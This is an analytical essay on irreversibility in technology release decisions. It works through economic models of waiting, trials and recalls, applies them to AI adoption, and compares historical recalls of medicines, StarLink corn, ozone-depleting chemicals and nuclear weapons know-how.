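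In an all-or-nothing decision, a small chance that the release is permanent may not change the best choice. Let *q* be the probability that recall is impossible, and suppose that the planner finds this out before spending any money on the recall. The unrecoverable loss is then 30 if recall is possible and 100 if it is not, or 30 + 70*q* on average. An immediate release is worth 19 − 7*q*, so doubt about the recall lowers its value, but it still beats waiting as long as *q* is below one in seven.

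Viscusi also found that the value of the best policy is convex in the probability of irreversibility, meaning that its graph never rises above the straight line between any two of its points. In the example, the value falls from 19 to 18 as *q* rises from 0 to 1/7, then stays at 18 because the planner switches to waiting.

This shape makes it worthwhile to test beforehand whether a recall would work. If *q* is one in seven, a planner who must decide without knowing can expect 18. A planner who could test the recall before the launch would release the technology six times in seven, for 19, and otherwise wait, for 18. The average is about 18.86, so the test is worth about 0.86. The test is worth 0.5 if *q* is one half, and nothing if the planner is already sure whether a recall would work.

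### Paying for reversibility

So far, *c* and *ρ* have been fixed, but people can decide how thoroughly to clean up and can prepare for it in advance. In *Irreversibility and Restoration in Natural Resource Development*, Zhao and Zilberman (1999) examined projects that may turn out to do more harm than good and then need costly restoration. They found that the degree of irreversibility becomes a choice.

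Suppose the planner can choose between the usual recall, which removes 80 percent of the harm at a cost of 10, and a more thorough one, which removes 95 percent at a cost of 30. If the loss is 100, the unrecoverable loss *U* is 35 with the thorough recall and 30 with the usual one, so the planner should choose the usual recall. If the loss is 10,000, the thorough recall cuts *U* from 2,010 to 530, so the planner should choose it instead. The same release can therefore be more or less reversible depending on how much harm people find when they undo it.

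A developer can also spend money before a release to make it easier to undo, for example by keeping a register of buyers or paying a rival to keep the older product in production. The waiting rule limits how much this is worth. Releasing now would be worth 22 if reversal were perfect and free, and waiting is worth 18, so a planner who can wait should never pay more than 4 for reversibility, however large the possible loss. That 4 is the first-period benefit *b*, because reversibility only lets such a planner start earlier. For a planner who must release now or never, reversibility is worth up to 10, because perfect reversibility would raise the value of the release from 12 to 22.

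Zhao and Zilberman also point out that discounting may encourage people to develop now and restore later. In the release example, the benefit of releasing early comes at once, before the cost of reversal. If the second period is 30 years away and the discount rate is about 2.3 percent a year, *δ* is roughly one half, and the break-even value of *U* rises from 40 to 80. The half-reliable recall, which was not good enough without discounting, now justifies an immediate release, because releasing is worth 9.5 and waiting is worth 9. The calculation is sound if the same person gets the benefit and pays for the recall. Over 30 years, those may well be different people, and whether the later group should count for half as much is an ethical question that the waiting rule cannot settle.

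### When people would want to go back

Whether a decision is permanent matters only if people might learn something that would make them want to reverse it. Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, examined this condition for pollution that builds up, such as greenhouse gases. As in the climate dilemma described earlier, lasting pollution is a reason to cut emissions now, but it is also a reason to wait that money spent on control equipment can't be recovered.

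*Double Irreversibility and Environmental Policy Design* (Pommeret and Prieur, 2009) explains that Kolstad represented the permanence of pollution by not allowing emissions to fall below zero. A government that receives bad news can then stop polluting, but cannot remove what is already in the air. This limit matters only if the news is so bad that the government would want to remove gas from the atmosphere as well as stop adding to it. That never happened in Kolstad's simulations with the numbers chosen. Only the permanence of pollution-control equipment mattered, and the prospect of learning favoured weaker controls and higher emissions.

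Other models produce different results. Pommeret and Prieur included both kinds of permanence in a model with no final period, and chose its numbers to resemble the real problem. The best level of pollution was lower than it would be if everything were reversible. One reason may be that the harm from each unit of pollution varies randomly in their model, with no upper limit, so there is always some chance that the government will regret its past emissions. Saphores and Carr, in *Pollution Reduction, Environmental Uncertainty, and the Irreversibility Effect*, found no simple irreversibility effect when uncertainty is small. Dangl and Wirl (2007) found that whether people can recover pollutants after emitting them affects the best policy only if the future impact of today's emissions is uncertain.

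The same question arises for a technology. People may still be glad to have the technology after some kinds of bad news. A medicine may prove to have an unpleasant side effect and still do its patients more good than any alternative. Nobody would then want to withdraw it, so *L* is zero, and a planner who waited for the news would have lost the first-period benefit and gained nothing by waiting.

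In other cases, a company would want to stop selling the technology but would have little need to recall what it had already sold. If gardeners use up each can of pesticide within a season, ending sales may prevent 90 of the 100 in damage, at a cost of perhaps 2. The unrecoverable loss is then 12 without any recall, and the company should release the pesticide at once if the chance of harm is below one in three. If the cans last for twenty years, ending sales prevents much less of the damage, and the decision depends on whether the company can get them back.

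## Does a reversible release teach more than waiting?

The waiting rule assumes that a planner who waits and a planner who releases get the same information at the same time. That assumption fits harms that researchers can find in a laboratory. A chemist can test whether the garden pesticide poisons fish before any gardener buys it. This is learning before use, which comes from time and testing whether or not anyone releases the technology. Other harms appear only when people use the technology. Gardeners may spray three times the recommended dose, or pests may become resistant. If the company can learn about these harms only from use, it will know no more about them after five years of waiting than it does today.

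Graham-Tomasi noted in a 1993 review that the standard model of quasi-option value assumes that what a planner learns does not depend on what the planner does. Miller and Lad dropped that assumption in *Flexibility, learning, and irreversibility in environmental decisions* (1984), where they considered land decisions in which developing some of the land may itself provide information. Fisher and Hanemann defended the older result in 1987, finding that quasi-option value stays positive under a surprising range of assumptions about learning. They also stressed that it differs from the net benefit of preservation, which can be negative.

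Suppose that in the two-period example, harm can be discovered only through use, one period after use begins. A planner who waits and then releases gets no warning in time, so waiting is worth 8 rather than 18. Releasing now is still worth 12 if the release is permanent, and 19 if it can be recalled with an unrecoverable loss of 30. Releasing now is therefore better in both cases, and there is no longer a middle range of risk in which a release passes the ordinary test but waiting is better.

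The planner can also run a trial that gives a tenth of users the technology in the first period. Suppose this is enough to show for certain whether the technology is harmful. The trial brings a benefit of 0.4. If the technology is harmful, only a tenth of the loss occurs, which is 10 if the trial is permanent and 3 if the planner can recall it at a tenth of the usual cost.

| Choice | Permanent release | Release with recall |
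|---|---|---|
| Release to everyone now | 12 | 19 |
| Trial with a tenth of users, then decide | 17.4 | 18.1 |
| Wait, then release without news | 8 | 8 |
| Wait, if testing alone would reveal the truth | 18 | 18 |

The trial is most useful when the planner could not recall a full release. It raises the value of a permanent technology from 12 to 17.4, nearly as much as waiting would be worth if laboratory tests could settle the question. With a good recall, the planner does slightly better by releasing to everyone. A trial and a recall both limit the loss while the news arrives, so a planner who has one needs the other less.

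### If learning comes with time

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, modelled learning before use across a whole economy. Each sector uses an old technology and can switch to a new one that improves faster, such as generative AI. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which they call a "disaster". If that happens, every sector using it suffers damage, and each may be unable to switch back. Their example is secondary schools, which might be unable to give up language models even after it became clear that these harmed students' learning.

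Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster is coming. If one is, it arrives at a random time, so each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one will ever happen. In the numerical example, the chance of a disaster starts at 20 percent, and the average time to arrival, if there is one, is 20 years. The chance falls to about 8 percent after 20 years without a disaster and 3 percent after 40. Society learns at the same pace if no sector uses the technology as it does if every sector uses it.

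A sector should switch when

gain from switching today > *p* × *λ* × *η* × *K*,

where *p* is the current estimate of the chance of a disaster, *λ* is the yearly rate at which a disaster would arrive, *η* is the chance that the sector could not switch back, and *K* is the lasting loss if it could not. As *p* falls and the new technology pulls ahead of the old, more sectors pass the test, beginning with those that would suffer the least damage. The best path is therefore gradual.

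Adoption can also be very slow. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that half of the sectors would be stuck with the new technology and that damage would be between one and five times a sector's output. If the new technology improves by 2.6 percent a year and the old one by 2 percent, the first sectors switch after about 18 years in their formula and the last after a little over 40. If the new technology instead improves by 3.8 percent a year, the first sectors switch after about nine years, but the last switch after almost 60. Faster progress makes being stuck worse because damage grows with the technology's power.

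All of this delay depends on irreversibility. If every sector could switch back, *η* would be zero and each should adopt the new technology as soon as it was better than the old one. Partial reversibility gives results in between. In the slower-growth case, cutting *η* from one half to one tenth brings the first adoption forward from year 18 to about year 6, and the last to about year 22.

The assumption about learning matters just as much. In this example, nobody uses the technology for the first 18 years, yet the estimated risk falls from 20 to 9 percent. If the estimate stayed at 20 percent because nobody was using the technology, the same formula would delay adoption in the first sectors for about 37 years, until the new technology was good enough to justify that risk. Acemoglu and Lensman defend their assumption by arguing that people can gradually recognise many misuses before a technology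 is widespread. They accept that early adoption might speed up learning or add to the risk, and they leave the question of experiments to later work.

### If learning comes from use

In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) replied with a two-period model in which the chance of detecting harm equals the share of the economy that adopts the technology in the first period. If a quarter of the economy adopts a harmful technology, the planner has a one-in-four chance of finding out before the second period, and if everyone adopts it, the planner is sure to find out. Each unit of adoption brings a benefit *b* per period and, if the technology is harmful, damage *d*, which is larger than *b*.

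Suppose that *b* is 1, *d* is 3 and the discount factor *δ* is 0.9. A planner who never expects to learn anything should adopt if the probability of harm *p* is below *b*/*d*, or 33 percent. If adoption is reversible, a planner who adopts fully at the start gets an expected 1 − 3*p* in the first period. In the second, the planner keeps the technology if it is harmless and drops it otherwise, which is worth 0.9(1 − *p*) today. The total is 1.9 − 3.9*p*, so full adoption is worthwhile up to

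*p* = (1 + *δ*)*b* / (*d* + *δb*) = 1.9/3.9, or 49 percent.

Between 33 and 49 percent, the planner expects to lose in the first period and accepts the loss as the price of finding out. (Gans's 2024 draft has a minus sign in this denominator, which would put the threshold at 90 percent, but the draft's own payoff equation gives a plus.)

Even this "reversible" adoption is only partly reversible. Dropping a harmful technology after the first period avoids the second period's damage, which has a present value of 2.7, but not the 3 already suffered. Reversal therefore avoids a little under half of the total harm.

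If adoption is irreversible, whoever adopts in the first period is stuck with the technology in the second. When a share *x* adopts first and the rest follow unless harm appears, the expected payoff is

(*x* + *δ*)(*b* − *pd*) + *δp*(*d* − *b*)*x*(1 − *x*).

The first term is the plan's value without learning, and the second is the value of learning. Learning helps only if the technology is harmful (*p*) and the planner detects this (*x*), and the planner can then spare only those who have not yet adopted (1 − *x*). It therefore has no value if nobody adopts early or if everyone does. Full adoption is best only up to *p* = *b*/(*d* + *δ*(*d* − *b*)), or 21 percent. Above that, the planner should start with part of the economy.

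| Probability of harm | Best first-period share if reversible | Best first-period share if irreversible | Best share with no learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 25% | 100% | 78% | 100% |
| 30% | 100% | 59% | 100% |
| 35% | 100% | 46% | 0 |
| 40% | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the irreversible case, the best share drops to zero at about 37 percent. Under the draft's formula, partial adoption would continue up to 42 percent, but never adopting is better above 37 percent.

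A planner who could count on laboratory tests to reveal the truth by the second period would also fully adopt an irreversible technology if the risk were no more than 21 percent. Above that level, this planner would wait. Learning from use and learning before use therefore lead to the same decision when the risk is low. At moderate risk, only learning from use calls for a limited release.

Gans summarises the results in terms of how the prospect of learning changes first-period adoption. An optimistic planner is one who would adopt based on present information, which in the example means *p* is below 33 percent.

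| | Reversible adoption | Irreversible adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from use | Faster | Slower if optimistic, faster or unchanged if pessimistic |
| Learning before use | No change | Slower if optimistic, no change if pessimistic |

Only one of the four cases gives a clear reason to speed up. In the version published the next year, Gans again concludes that learning from use generally favours faster adoption, especially when adoption is reversible. But an optimistic planner who cannot reverse adoption should still slow down.

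Gans also found that reducing harm and learning from use can be substitutes. In the reversible case, the prospect of learning adds *δp*(*d* − *b*) to the value of each unit of early adoption. If *p* is 30 percent, that is 0.54. If better defences cut the damage from 3 to 2, it falls to 0.27, because discovering a smaller harm is worth less. Early adoption still becomes more attractive overall, because lower damage also reduces the expected harm in the first period. Full adoption is then worthwhile up to a 66 percent chance of harm, instead of 49 percent.

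### Which harms show only in use?

The disagreement between the two models is largely about facts. Gans suggests that laboratory evidence carries over well when a product behaves much the same in the laboratory and in the world, as medicines and building materials do. It carries over less well when people change their behaviour in response to the product. A school that tests a language model for a term might find that it makes assessment harder and students less motivated, but could miss new ways of learning that teachers and students would develop over several years. The school might therefore underestimate a useful technology, and people who run a short test of a harmful social media algorithm might underestimate its harm.

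Economic Policy's summary of the argument, *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, lists misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as harms that are hard to assess without real deployment. Some developers take a similar view. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in an interview that the only way to address the risks of AI is to "ship product and learn", a remark that Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles quote in a later paper.

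That goes too far if it covers every risk. Whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon is something that experts can test before release, and nobody should want to learn it from use. The same technology may thus have some harms that call for laboratory work and others that call for a trial. Waiting is also no guarantee of learning before use. Somebody has to pay for the tests, and a pause during which nobody runs any is worth no more than the 8 in the example. (A country that waits may still learn from use elsewhere, if another country has gone first and reports honestly on what happened.)

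### How large should a trial be?

In Gans's reversible case, the planner always chooses full adoption or none, because Gans assumes that the chance of detecting harm rises in proportion to adoption, so we learn as much from the last user as from the first. In practice, we often learn the most from the first few thousand users. Suppose that releasing Gans's technology to 5 percent of the economy were certain to reveal any harm. If the planner could undo this trial, it would be better than never releasing the technology as long as the chance of harm was no more than 90 percent. If the planner could not undo it, the limit would be 83 percent. When a trial is small and informative, it matters little whether it can be reversed. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans (2024) accordingly recommended more small-scale experiments instead of a pause, while it is still possible to limit the damage.

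Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, worked out the best size for such a trial. In their model, a trial with *n* users produces information with probability (*n*/*κ*)^*a*, where *κ* is the number of users at which information is certain and *a* is below 1, so that each extra user adds less than the one before. If releasing to everyone looks harmful on present information, the best trial size is

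*n* = *κ*(*a*Λ*N*/*κ*)^(1/(1 − *a*)),

up to a maximum of *κ*. *N* is the whole population. Λ is a ratio: the expected later gain from acting on the information, for each person in the population, divided by the expected net harm now for each person in the trial.

In a population of one million, with *κ* at 100,000, *a* at one half and Λ at 0.1, the best trial has 25,000 users and a 50 percent chance of producing information. If the expected harm to each trial user doubles, Λ halves, and the best trial shrinks to 6,250 users with a 25 percent chance. The best trial size therefore depends heavily on how harmful people think the technology is, which is what the trial is meant to find out.

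This is also why developers and regulators disagree. A developer bears only part of the harm to others and, in the model, is also more optimistic about it, so the developer wants a larger trial. Guerreiro and colleagues found that an ordinary tax on use cannot fully correct this when the regulator does not know what the developer believes. In their two-stage solution, the regulator first allows full release or limits the number of users, then uses the results to approve the technology or order its withdrawal. Their example of a limited release meant to produce information is Project Glasswing, through which the AI company Anthropic restricted access to its Claude Mythos model in April 2026.

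A study of the Baltic Sea gives an example from outside AI of how large a test should be. Parts of the deep Baltic have lost their oxygen, and engineers have proposed pumping oxygen-rich water down to them. In *Optimal geoengineering experiments*, Ahlvik and Iho (2018) asked how much of this a planner should do before knowing whether it works. They distinguish two ways the prospect of learning affects the answer. The "inquisitive effect" is the value of the information itself and always favours a larger test. The "flexibility effect" comes from preparing to expand the scheme or scale it down afterwards, and it can favour a larger or a smaller test. With their numbers for the Baltic, the expected marginal benefit of pumping was below its cost, so a planner who ignored learning would have had no reason to start. When they accounted for learning, they found that a field test at about 10 percent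 of full scale would be optimal.

### What a trial can miss

In the two-period example, a trial with a tenth of users was certain to reveal harm. Suppose instead that it reveals harm with probability *k*, and that the planner releases to everyone if no harm appears. For a permanent technology, the trial is then worth 8.4 + 9*k*, which is more than the 12 from releasing to everyone at once only if *k* is above 40 percent. A weaker trial gives up most of the first-period benefit and, if the technology is harmful, usually still leads to a full release a period later.

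Rare harms are hard to detect in a trial. If a medicine kills one user in 10,000, a trial with 3,000 people has only a 26 percent chance of including a death it caused. A 95 percent chance would require about 30,000 people. Suppose the company initially thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the medicine carries this risk. A trial of 3,000 people without a death should lower that estimate only to 7.6 percent, while one of 30,000 should lower it to about half a percent. Even if a death occurs, somebody has to notice that the medicine caused it, which is hard if patients often die of the same thing anyway.

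Adding users to a trial does not help if the harm is slow. A one-year trial of a pesticide that causes cancer after ten years will not detect the cancer, however many gardeners take part. Guerreiro and colleagues allow for this by treating the harm seen in a trial as an imperfect measure of the long-run harm. In their model, the doubt that remains after the trial can justify withdrawing a technology even if its results looked fairly good. Models that treat every period without observed harm as good news need more care, because a harmless first year provides almost no evidence about harms that take longer than a year to appear.

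A small trial can miss effects that appear only at a large scale. The biologist Nancy Rabalais raised this objection to the Baltic scheme in an interview with Motherboard. An earlier oxygenation study had covered about 0.14 cubic kilometres of water, while the Baltic holds nearly 21,000, about 150,000 times as much. Pumps that work in a fjord might disturb currents or nutrients in a whole sea. Small trials can also miss harms that come from everyone using a technology at once. If all trading firms use a new algorithm, they may all sell at the same moment. A trial with 1 percent of firms could run for years without revealing this, because those firms' mistakes would be small relative to the market.

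A small trial can even slow learning. In *Solar Geoengineering, Learning, and Experimentation* (2021), Kelly, Heutel and colleagues studied a plan to cool the planet by putting reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. Nobody knows exactly how well this would work, or how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide. A planner learns about both from the temperature record, which also contains random weather variation. As carbon dioxide accumulates, the warming becomes easier to see against that variation. But a small or medium deployment cancels some of the warming, which makes the rest harder to detect.

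In their simulations, only an unrealistically large deployment would speed up learning. The best policy still used some geoengineering for its cooling effect, despite the lost information, typically offsetting at most 4 percent of carbon dioxide's warming effect. This result applies to deployment across the whole planet. It does not rule out useful laboratory work or local experiments, which would not obscure the global temperature signal.

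### Trials that spread

A trial can limit the loss only if it stays small, which is a separate requirement from being reversible. Guerreiro and colleagues conclude that a trial is pointless if the release cannot be reversed, so the regulator should allow the technology if its expected benefits exceed its expected harms and otherwise forbid it. Gans finds that a limited release can be worthwhile even when the people who adopt the technology are stuck with it. The results differ because Gans assumes that the remaining users can still be spared, while Guerreiro and colleagues represent irreversibility by giving the second period no weight, which leaves nothing for the trial's information to change. Gans's assumption fits a medical implant that surgeons cannot remove, while that of Guerreiro and colleagues fits a technology that spreads by itself from the trial to everyone else.

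Many technologies fall between these two. The earlier trial with 5 percent of the economy reveals harm for certain but cannot be undone. Suppose the technology also has some chance of escaping the trial and reaching everyone in the first period.

| Chance that the trial spreads to everyone | Highest probability of harm at which the trial beats never releasing, if damage is 3 | The same, if damage is 30 |
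|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83% | 26% |
| 10% | 65% | 12% |
| 50% | 42% | 5% |
| 100% | 33% | 3% |

A one-in-ten chance of escape lowers the acceptable risk by about a fifth when the damage is 3, but by more than half when it is 30. So for more dangerous technologies, the case for a trial depends more on how well people can contain the technology than on how much the trial would teach them.

The form of a trial can matter more than its size. A company can let a thousand people use an AI model on its own computers and switch off their access if something goes wrong. If it instead gives them copies of the model's parameters, any of them can pass a copy on, so the trial may not stay small. A gene drive, a genetic change designed to spread through a wild population, is a clearer example of the problem because a few released animals may be enough to start the spread. Researchers can learn a good deal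 about a gene drive from caged animals, but not how it behaves in the wild, and a trial in the wild may become a full release.

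## How completely have released technologies been recalled or suppressed?

The recalls in the worked examples had simple numbers, such as a cost of 10 for removing 80 percent of the harm, but real withdrawals are messier. Four cases are well enough documented to compare: medicines withdrawn for their side effects, a genetically engineered corn that got into food by mistake, chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and nuclear weapons, which no established nuclear power has given up, though scholars have studied how they could be unmade.

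The share recovered can mean the share of countries that stopped selling a product, the share of the product that is gone, or the share of the harm repaired. These shares can differ widely. The world has phased out nearly all production of ozone-depleting chemicals for the uses the Montreal Protocol controls, yet the air over Antarctica is only about a third of the way back to its earlier state.

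### Medicines

A medicine ought to be one of the easier technologies to withdraw, because a regulator licenses it, a known company supplies it, and patients use up what they have within weeks or months. Once the regulator revokes the licence and pharmacies return their stock, little of the product is left.

*Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2016) covers prescription medicines that companies or regulators took off the market because of suspected harm. The medicines were found by searching World Health Organization lists, regulators' websites, textbooks and medical databases. Nearly all the withdrawals happened between 1953 and 2013. Liver damage was the most common reason, at 18 percent, and deaths contributed to a quarter of the withdrawals.

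| Interval | All 462 products: median years (middle half) | Launched after 1960: median years (middle half) |
|---|---|---|
| Launch to first report of the harm | 8 (2–20) | 4 (1–10) |
| First report to first withdrawal | 6 (1–15) | 3 (0–8) |
| Launch to first withdrawal | 18 (6–34) | 10 (3–19) |

(The medians of the shorter intervals do not add up to the median of the whole.)

These delays limit how much harm a withdrawal can prevent. Suppose a harmful drug would otherwise have stayed in steady use for 30 years. Even if every country withdrew it on the same day, a withdrawal after 10 years would prevent only two-thirds of the harm, and one after 18 years only 40 percent.

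Harms were reported sooner for newer drugs, and Onakpoya and colleagues credit better monitoring for much of this improvement. Part of it, though, is probably an artifact of the review's end date. A drug launched in 2003 could enter the review only if it was withdrawn within about ten years, while a drug launched in 1953 had sixty. Harms that take twenty years to emerge are therefore missing from the recent figures. The review also found that regulators and companies took just as long to respond when doctors noticed a problem early.

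One reason may be weak evidence. For 71 percent of withdrawals, the best evidence available beforehand was case reports, in which doctors describe what happened to particular patients. Only 7 percent rested on randomised trials or systematic reviews. A regulator with only a handful of case reports has to choose between acting on them and waiting while more patients take the drug. Reliance on case reports has fallen from 85 percent for products launched in the 1950s to 35 percent for those launched from 2000 to 2008, although the last group has only 26 products.

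The intervals also end when the first country withdraws a product. Of the 462 products, only 43 (9 percent) were withdrawn worldwide, and 179 were withdrawn in a single country. European countries withdrew 309 of the products and African countries 63, although Africa has more countries. The delay between the first report and a withdrawal was also usually longer in Africa than in Europe. Onakpoya and colleagues cite a WHO finding that 39 percent of African countries lack adequate capacity to regulate medicines.

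Some of this gap may be harmless. Some drugs may have been sold in only one country, so withdrawing them there was enough, and some drugs withdrawn in Europe may never have reached Africa. But this cannot explain the whole gap, because *Withdrawn medicines included in the essential medicines lists of 136 countries* compared records of withdrawals with governments' lists of the medicines their health systems most need, and found withdrawn medicines on those lists.

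When a drug is withdrawn, the manufacturer loses revenue, patients for whom the drug worked lose it, and the public may trust other medicines less. The two-period example left out this kind of harm because the planner always learned the truth. Suppose instead that a good technology has a 5 percent chance of triggering a false alarm. A planner who has released it then recalls it needlessly, losing 10 on the recall and the later benefit of 20. The value of releasing now, with the reliable recall, drops from 19 to 17.65. The value of waiting drops from 18 to 17.1, because a false alarm would stop the planner from ever releasing the technology. Releasing now is still better, but its lead shrinks from 1 to 0.55, because only a planner who has already released the technology loses 10 on a needless recall.

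Regulators can correct some of these mistakes. The review includes products that later returned to the market, some in safer formulations. But a patient's injury may be permanent, and withdrawing a drug cannot reverse the deaths it has already caused.

### A corn that was not meant for food

StarLink was a corn variety engineered to produce Cry9C, a protein that kills certain insect pests. In laboratory tests that imitated the human stomach, the protein broke down slowly, which made it more likely to cause allergies. This was the US Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) only safety objection, according to its *White Paper on the Possible Presence of Cry9C Protein*, so in 1998 the agency approved StarLink for animal feed and industrial uses but not for human food. The University of Hawaii's *GMOs and Human Health III* reports that farmers planted less than 10,000 acres that year and almost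 250,000 the next, about a third of 1 percent of the country's corn.

In September 2000, about two years after the approval, campaigners announced that a laboratory had found StarLink in taco shells. StarLink's owner, Aventis CropScience, gave up the registration before the end of the year. Detection and withdrawal were much faster than for a typical medicine, partly because the campaigners only had to find a protein that should not have been there, rather than show that anyone was ill, and a test for the protein existed.

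Removing the grain took far longer. Grain elevators pool corn from many farms, so a small amount of StarLink could turn up in many shipments. Pollen could also carry the new gene into neighbouring fields. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) advised mills to test all yellow corn, and a 2007 Federal Register notice reported a total of more than 4 million tests in seven years.

The programme worked: EPA reported that 99.99 percent of the more than 412 million bushels tested in 2006 were negative. Roughly 41,000 bushels still tested positive, six years after sales of the seed had ended. In its final assessment, EPA (2008) estimated that daily intake of the protein had fallen from at most 57 micrograms per person in 2000 to 0.007 micrograms in 2006, even for people who ate a lot of corn. These estimates imply a reduction of more than 99.9 percent, but that figure is uncertain because the first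 estimate is an upper bound and the second is for high-end exposure.

EPA concluded before the last traces had disappeared that more testing would not make anyone safer. In April 2008, seven and a half years after the discovery, the FDA withdrew its advice to test. This was sensible, because each further test cost about as much as the first but found almost nothing.

Although StarLink covered little land, Aventis and a seed company agreed in 2003 to pay about $110 million to farmers who had not grown it but had lost sales or income because of it. That sum excludes the cost of the tests, the food pulled from shops and the grain diverted to other uses.

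The recall was easier because American farmers generally buy new hybrid corn seed each year instead of replanting their own, so ending seed sales stopped most of the supply. Corn also rarely survives long without a farmer, whereas a weed with the same gene might have persisted. Other corn varieties were readily available, so no farmer needed StarLink.

The StarLink case is good evidence about how completely people can recover a product. It is poor evidence about how much harm a recall can prevent, because EPA found no scientific evidence linking StarLink to any allergic reaction, and there may have been no harm to undo.

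The original approval of StarLink corn, for feed but not food, was itself a limited release that did not stay limited. It depended on thousands of farmers and grain handlers keeping StarLink apart from other corn that looked the same. According to a case study published by the Pew Charitable Trusts, EPA responded by ending such split approvals, so a crop must now be approved for food before anyone can sell it as feed. The study describes the wider problem of making sure that people obey the conditions of an approval as more important than StarLink itself.

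### Chemicals already in the air

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) came into use around 1930 as safe refrigerants, and manufacturers later used them in spray cans and foam. In 1974, more than 40 years after CFCs were introduced, chemists first warned that the chemicals could destroy ozone high in the atmosphere, where it screens out ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. In 1987, governments agreed on a response, the Montreal Protocol, 13 years after the first warning.

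The Montreal Protocol suppresses ozone-depleting substances by restricting their production and use, but nobody can recall gas that has already escaped. Judged by its direct aim, the treaty is about as successful as suppression has ever been. In November 2026 the Ozone Secretariat, which administers it, reported that countries had phased out 99.5 percent of these substances.

The atmosphere is recovering much more slowly, because many of the gases last for decades. Their level in the Antarctic stratosphere peaked around 2000 and has since fallen about a third of the way back to where it was before the ozone hole appeared, according to the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The article also cites the official 2022 scientific assessment, which found that if current policies continue, ozone should return to its 1980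 level by about 2045 over the Arctic, 2040 over the rest of the world outside the polar regions, and 2066 over the Antarctic, 79 years after the treaty. The next full assessment, which is due at the end of 2026 according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), may revise these dates.

The size of the ozone hole in any one year is a poor guide to whether the ozone layer's recovery is on course after the phase-out of ozone-destroying chemicals. The 2025 hole was one of the weakest in more than three decades. The mass of missing ozone peaked at 36.7 million tons, against an average of 50.1 million for 1990–2010 (WMO, 2026). The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA (2026), the US agency that measures the hole along with NASA, attributed its size to unusually strong winds around Antarctica, which kept the air there cold enough for ozone destruction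 over a wider area. The hole reached 27.1 million square kilometres, and one of the scientists estimated that it could have been up to 3.5 million square kilometres larger if the chemicals were still at their 2000 peak.

Some of the remaining problem is old stocks of CFCs, which are still leaking from building insulation and landfills (Axios, *Ozone layer on track for full recovery after UN treaty "success story"*, 2025). The rest comes partly from an exemption in the Protocol, which does not restrict ozone-depleting substances that factories use as feedstocks (raw materials for making other chemicals). Negotiators assumed that only 0.5 percent of this material would escape (Reimann, Western and colleagues, *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, 2026).

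Both the leak rate and the volume turned out to be higher than expected. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports the study's findings that the use of these feedstocks grew by 163 percent between 2000 and 2024 and that about 3.6 percent now escapes. A forecast that applied the assumed leak rate to the volume in 2000 would have underestimated today's emissions by a factor of about 19. Reimann and colleagues estimate that, at current rates, the leaks will delay the recovery of the ozone layer over the middle latitudes by about seven years (range 6 to 11). Half a percent of a technology's output can look too small to regulate while its other uses are much larger, but it matters a great deal once those uses have stopped.

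The work also still costs money, nearly 40 years after the treaty. In November 2026, countries agreed on a fund of $695 million for 2027 to 2029 to help developing countries meet their obligations. The fund covers only part of the expense, since manufacturers and consumers pay for much of the switch to other chemicals. Some of the money is for phasing down hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which many manufacturers adopted to replace CFCs. HFCs do not destroy ozone, but they are powerful greenhouse gases, and a 2016 amendment to the Protocol requires countries to cut them too. Because the CFC phase-out created this problem, the cost of phasing down HFCs should count as part of the cost of reversing CFCs.

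At the same meeting, governments failed to agree on how to run new atmospheric monitoring stations or on measures against illegal trade. Lasting suppression depends on sustained, effective monitoring, because factories that know how to make a banned gas can always start again.

### Can people forget how to build a bomb?

The other three cases deal mostly with products, but suppressing nuclear weapons would also mean dealing with knowledge. In their 1995 article *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi questioned the common claim that nuclear weapons cannot be uninvented. Tacit knowledge is skill that people have not written down, and sometimes could not, such as an experienced welder's sense of when a joint is sound.

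MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed nuclear weapon designers and studied how the bomb spread from country to country. They concluded that building one depends on tacit knowledge as well as published physics. Computer models of an explosion are approximate, so designers need judgement to decide when to trust them. Designers acquire this judgement by working with experienced colleagues and comparing predictions with test results. If design work stopped for long enough, the people with this judgement would retire and die without training anyone. A later team would then have to reinvent part of the technology instead of copying it, and in this limited sense nuclear weapons would have been uninvented.

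The history gives this view some support. The Soviet Union had a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs by 1945, but did not test a copy until August 1949. Britain decided to build a bomb in January 1947 and did not test one until October 1952, even though British physicists had worked on the American bomb at Los Alamos. Los Alamos, by comparison, opened in 1943 and tested a bomb in July 1945. But these dates are weak evidence about tacit knowledge, because both countries also had to build reactors and plants to make the plutonium, however good their instructions were.

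A later American case better isolates the loss of skill. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2009 that the government had been unable to make Fogbank, a classified material it needed to refurbish old warheads. The government had made Fogbank in the 1980s but kept few records of the process, and almost all the staff who understood it had left. Recovering the ability cost about $69 million and delayed the refurbishment by about a year. Only one material was involved, and the country still had its laboratories, its budget and thousands of warheads to examine.

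Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, extended the argument from designers to the whole weapons complex, meaning the laboratories, factories, suppliers, agencies and political supporters that keep an arsenal going. The complex survives only if someone funds the programmes, modernises the sites, refurbishes the weapons, trains recruits and keeps politicians interested. When this effort lapses, the complex starts to deteriorate and becomes steadily harder to rebuild.

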